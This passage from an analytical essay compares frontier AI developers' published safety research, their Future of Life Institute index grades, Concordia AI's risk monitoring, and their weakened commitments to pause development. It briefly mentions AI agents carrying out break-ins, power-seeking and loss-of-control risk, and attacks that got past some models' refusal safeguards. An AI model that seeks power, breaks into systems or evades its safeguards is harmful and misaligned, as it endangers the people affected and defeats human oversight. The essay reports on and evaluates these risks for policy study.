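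A lack of money is a good explanation for Zhipu's output and perhaps Mistral's, but a poor one for Meta's. Meta is far larger than Anthropic and can afford as much safety research as it wants, yet Anthropic published five times as many papers. Alibaba, also a very large company, published four papers.

Secrecy could hide some work on misuse, for the reasons that Delaney and colleagues give, but it is a less convincing explanation for a lack of published interpretability research. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and has released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so it has little reason to conceal a paper on how its models work inside. It may not do this research, or may leave it to the many outsiders who can now study its models. Developers that release their weights can fairly claim to help safety research in a way that the index's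 count of papers doesn't measure.

Commercial value explains much of the pattern among the outside developers. They work mostly on misuse, content safety and reward hacking, all of which affect whether customers can use a product and whether a regulator will allow it. In May 2026, Concordia's monitoring of frontier models found a similar split in results. Safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

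The same explanation does not work well for the three labs, because they also study topics with little commercial value. The risks themselves do not fully explain their choice of topics either. The labs were already publishing on power-seeking between 2022 and 2024, when, according to Delaney and colleagues, there were few real-world examples of it. A company that waited for its own models to seek power would have started later. The inheritance view fits this early start best, since the labs' staff had learned to expect power-seeking before they could observe it.

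Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also teach these topics to new safety researchers through MATS, a training programme where Anthropic and OpenAI share a group of mentors and Google DeepMind has its own. The institute lists nearly the same subjects for all three companies, including model organisms, oversight of stronger models and the study of what happens inside a model. New researchers can therefore learn the same problems from competing companies before working at any of them. The institute found no formal mentoring programme and no dedicated grants for outside safety researchers at Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Alibaba.

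Other developers can now also take their topics from a published list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) has sections on assessing the risk of loss of control, testing AI systems, and checking that they work as specified. If Mistral or DeepSeek starts publishing on loss of control next year, the reason may be that list, its own test results or new recruits. Research notes from before July 2026 would help to identify the reason, especially if they recorded a fault in the company's own model that prompted the work.

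## Whether agreement on paper reaches practice

A developer can publish thresholds and study deception, and still release a model with weak safeguards. To find out whether agreement on paper affects what companies do, we need grades and tests from outsiders, and a record of what the companies did when caution conflicted with their commercial interests.

The Future of Life Institute, which counted the developers' research papers, also grades their safety practices twice a year. It hopes that bad publicity will offset the commercial pressure to neglect safety. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each covering only the domains they knew well and deciding how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then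 averaged the six domains to give each company an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Developer | Overall, summer 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D | C | B- |
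| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | C- | F | D- | D+ |
| Zhipu | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The industry as a whole scored lowest on "existential safety", which covers a company's preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three labs, which all worry about losing control of AI. These labs scored higher mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. The previous edition had similar results, and Fortune (2025) reported that reviewers found it "kind of jarring" to see companies pursue superintelligence without a plan for managing it.

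### The gap between third and fourth place

Google DeepMind, in third place, scored 0.69 points more than Meta, in fourth, which is the largest gap between adjacent companies in the ranking. A random ranking would put OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the top three places only once in 84 times. Their shared history may explain why they lead, but they also make some of the most capable models and have more money than most of the others, which could explain it too.

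The three labs are also less closely grouped than their rankings suggest. Anthropic scores 0.65 points above Google DeepMind, almost as far as Google DeepMind scores above Meta.

Meta trailed Google DeepMind by 0.70 points in the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and by 0.69 points a year later. Between those editions, Meta hired its new AI team, added loss of control to its framework and published its first report on Muse Spark. Its score rose by 0.26 points, but so did Zhipu's, without comparable hiring from the three labs. The institute changed some indicators between editions, so small changes in score may mean little.

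Meta nearly matches Google DeepMind in what it promises but is much further behind in testing and disclosure. On safety frameworks, Meta received a C-, one step below Google DeepMind's C. On risk assessment, which covers the tests that companies run, Meta received a D+, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each received a C+. On information sharing, Meta is four steps below Google DeepMind.

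The labs' practices also fall short of their promises. None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model helps people cause harm, although the labs' thresholds for weapons depend on that. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were using the model widely before outside testers finished some of their work, which left the risks during that period largely unexamined.

The labs also differ politically. Reviewers thought Anthropic's approach to AI legislation was generally constructive, but found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to safety rules. They saw a particular contrast between what DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says about risk and how its parent company, Google, lobbies.

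### Whether the index favours the three labs

A critic could say that the institute rewards companies for doing what the three labs do. If a developer published no framework and no research on deception, but let a competent state laboratory test every model and fixed whatever the laboratory found, its models might be very safe, and it would still fail several of the institute's domains.

The institute's choices give this objection some support. It grades published frameworks, a format that METR and Anthropic introduced, and it takes its list of research papers from AI Lab Watch. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. If all indicators in a domain counted equally, each of these two would be only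 a sixtieth of the overall grade.

The Future of Life Institute is also an advocate, and in early 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Some reviewers belong to the community that shaped the labs' priorities. David Krueger, for instance, initiated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk.

But the reviewers also criticize some of the labs' methods. One objected to interpretability as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", and another called monitoring of written reasoning untrustworthy. Reviewers have also credited approaches that the labs did not invent. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that Meta had the only outcome-based thresholds and that xAI had set numerical ones, though it faulted how both companies used them.

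The Chinese companies are the hardest to grade fairly. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law, which lets regulators suspend a service or impose fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Reviewers still described reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards existential risk. Their criticism is reasonable for severe risks, because the institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly covers them. The competent state laboratory in the example would be a good substitute for a company's own framework, but Chinese law does not yet require a state laboratory to do that job.

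The "current harms" domain partly tests the objection, because it covers safety benchmarks and reported incidents instead of frameworks. Zhipu and Alibaba both received a C- there, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta, which has a much better framework than either, received a D-, partly because of its record on children's safety. Incidents may count unfairly against companies with billions of users. Even so, the overall scores probably exaggerate how far Zhipu and Alibaba trail the labs. The objection is a much weaker defense of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which also did poorly in this domain.

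The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It has to assume that official reports are true, and it cannot check how well companies protect their model weights. It also gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in the table of results but C+ in the text, for the same score of 2.28.

The index's reviewers saw no evidence from after 3 June, so their grades do not reflect xAI's decision to drop its pass marks, Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3, or the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

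### Tests of the models themselves

Testers can measure a model's safeguards even if its developer has published nothing. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform runs the same tests on models from 15 developers, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score. The most worrying models have high capability scores and low safety scores.

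*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported Concordia's first results, for the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index that any model had reached rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. Models that reason step by step were much more capable than other models, but about equally safe.

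Developers' results differed widely:

- The GPT and Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas. They were also the only families whose scores always stayed above 80 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to 31 ways of getting around a model's refusals.
- DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax's models became riskier and then less risky in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.
- xAI's Grok models showed a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk. Concordia uses honesty as one early warning of this risk, although xAI had made honesty central to its own approach.
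- Tencent's Hunyuan models showed a steep rise in biological risk.

Google's Gemini is missing from the consistently low-risk group, although Google DeepMind's framework closely resembles those of OpenAI and Anthropic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a similar division in 2026. The safeguards on a Claude and a GPT model withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while those on a Gemini and a Grok model did not. Companies with very similar frameworks can therefore protect their models very differently. Models can also become safer without a published framework, as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's did on these measures.

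Concordia's choice of tests is not independent of the American safety community, because the Center for AI Safety helped develop some of them, such as WMDP and MASK. The scores still depend on how each model answers, and Concordia has no obvious reason to favour American companies.

In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the risk indices had since increased "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, so changes to its tests may account for part of the increase.

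Governments have focused on what the models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight models are now four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months in 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, but the estimate covers open models in general and does not compare individual Chinese companies.

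The governments that have tested safeguards on Chinese models found those safeguards weak. China's CAICT reached much the same conclusion about Chinese coding models as the American centre CAISI did about GLM-5.2, so the evidence doesn't come only from American officials, who have an interest in making these models look dangerous. Some developers may be responding to such concerns. Concordia AI reported on 29 October that Moonshot's Kimi model "curbs cyber offense".

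### The weakened promises to pause

The most demanding commitment in a safety framework is to stop development. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened this commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI now take account of what competitors do, and Meta allows development of a critical model to continue under safeguards. Reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier framework.

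One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It may have made it easier for other developers to do the same, but it cannot have started the trend, because OpenAI published its clause on competitors in April 2025 and Anthropic did not give up its promise to pause until 2026.

The new conditions are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which all four companies signed and which included no exception based on what competitors do.

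In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, within days of each other, that they supported having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Hassabis has said he would support a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. No company promised to stop first, and none specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

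In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading companies coordinate on safety standards and limits to "pace the frontier". The heads of OpenAI and xAI supported a slower pace, while Arthur Mensch of Mistral and the state-owned newspaper China Daily opposed the idea. Because of that ownership, China Daily's reaction is weak evidence of what DeepSeek or Alibaba thinks. Mark Zuckerberg's main contribution that month was the White House accord, which does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

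xAI and Mistral both failed the index, but xAI later supported a slower pace and Mistral opposed it, so the replies don't follow the companies' safety records. Supporting a joint slowdown commits a company to little until somebody proposes terms, so Musk's support is only slight evidence that xAI's priorities match those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Competition law could make a joint slowdown difficult even for companies that want one. Huijts warns in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that coordination among AI companies might break the EU's rules against anticompetitive agreements if it restricted innovation or disadvantaged new entrants. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful, as long as they do not keep competitors out. An agreement to develop more slowly is riskier because it looks more like an agreement to limit output. A company that promises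 to pause only if its rivals do may therefore be relying on an agreement it cannot legally make.

Existing EU safety law would not fill the gap. Huijts points out that the AI Act mostly excludes pre-market testing and models used only for internal research. A pause in development would matter most at these stages.

### Competition or descent

Commercial competition explains this retreat better than shared history does. Two of the conditions are explicitly about rivals, and reviewers saw the same reasoning in developers' frameworks generally. A company has a reason to write such a condition whether or not its staff once worked with its competitors' staff. Three of the four companies do share a history, so the idea of making promises conditional could have passed between them through staff or published documents.

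Descent also does not easily explain why the three labs' promises became weaker between 2023 and 2026, since the labs kept much of the same community and the same list of dangers. The promises had become harder to keep. Promising to stop at a threshold required no sacrifice while the threshold was distant, but by 2025 and 2026 the labs' models were reaching theirs.

A smaller lead over rivals also reduces what a company can achieve by stopping alone. Suppose a lab permanently withholds a model that is unusually good at cyberattacks. Defenders gain about eight months to prepare if open models are eight months behind, but only five if the gap is five months, and the lab loses its customers either way. The narrowing gap that the UK institute measured therefore makes a unilateral pause less useful for safety and more expensive for the company.

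Economists distinguish two situations in which everyone continues even though everyone would be better off if all stopped. In an "assurance game", each company would rather stop if it is sure the others will too, so a reliable way to check that they have stopped would be enough. In a "prisoner's dilemma", each company would gain most by continuing while the others stopped, so an agreement also needs penalties. The labs' offers fit an assurance game, but their behaviour so far fits either one, because nobody has presented them with an agreement they could verify.

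Meta is the least certain of the four cases. It did not share the three labs' history when it first promised to stop, which favours competition as the explanation. But it changed the promise after hiring many of the labs' former staff, so the new wording could have come from them. Its move away from open weights may also have contributed to the change.

Shared ideas help explain which companies had pause commitments to withdraw. METR designed the commitment, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were the first to adopt it. Mistral and DeepSeek have published no framework, so outsiders have nothing to check for weakened commitments. The most careful companies seem to be the ones retreating partly because they put more in writing than the others.

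Military use of AI is a second case. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies reversed their bans on military applications, and xAI and Mistral also sought defence work. A shared origin cannot explain why six companies with such different histories moved in the same direction. Large contracts and government pressure are more likely reasons.

Competition has not determined every decision, however. Concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted use of its model and lost a Pentagon contract. OpenAI put its largest planned training run of its kind on hold after the Hugging Face break-in, and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions were costly, and neither company waited for its competitors to do the same. Legal pressure may have influenced OpenAI as much as the danger did. Last Week in AI reports that the break-in also led to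 a bill in Congress and a demand from 15 state attorneys general that the company preserve its records.
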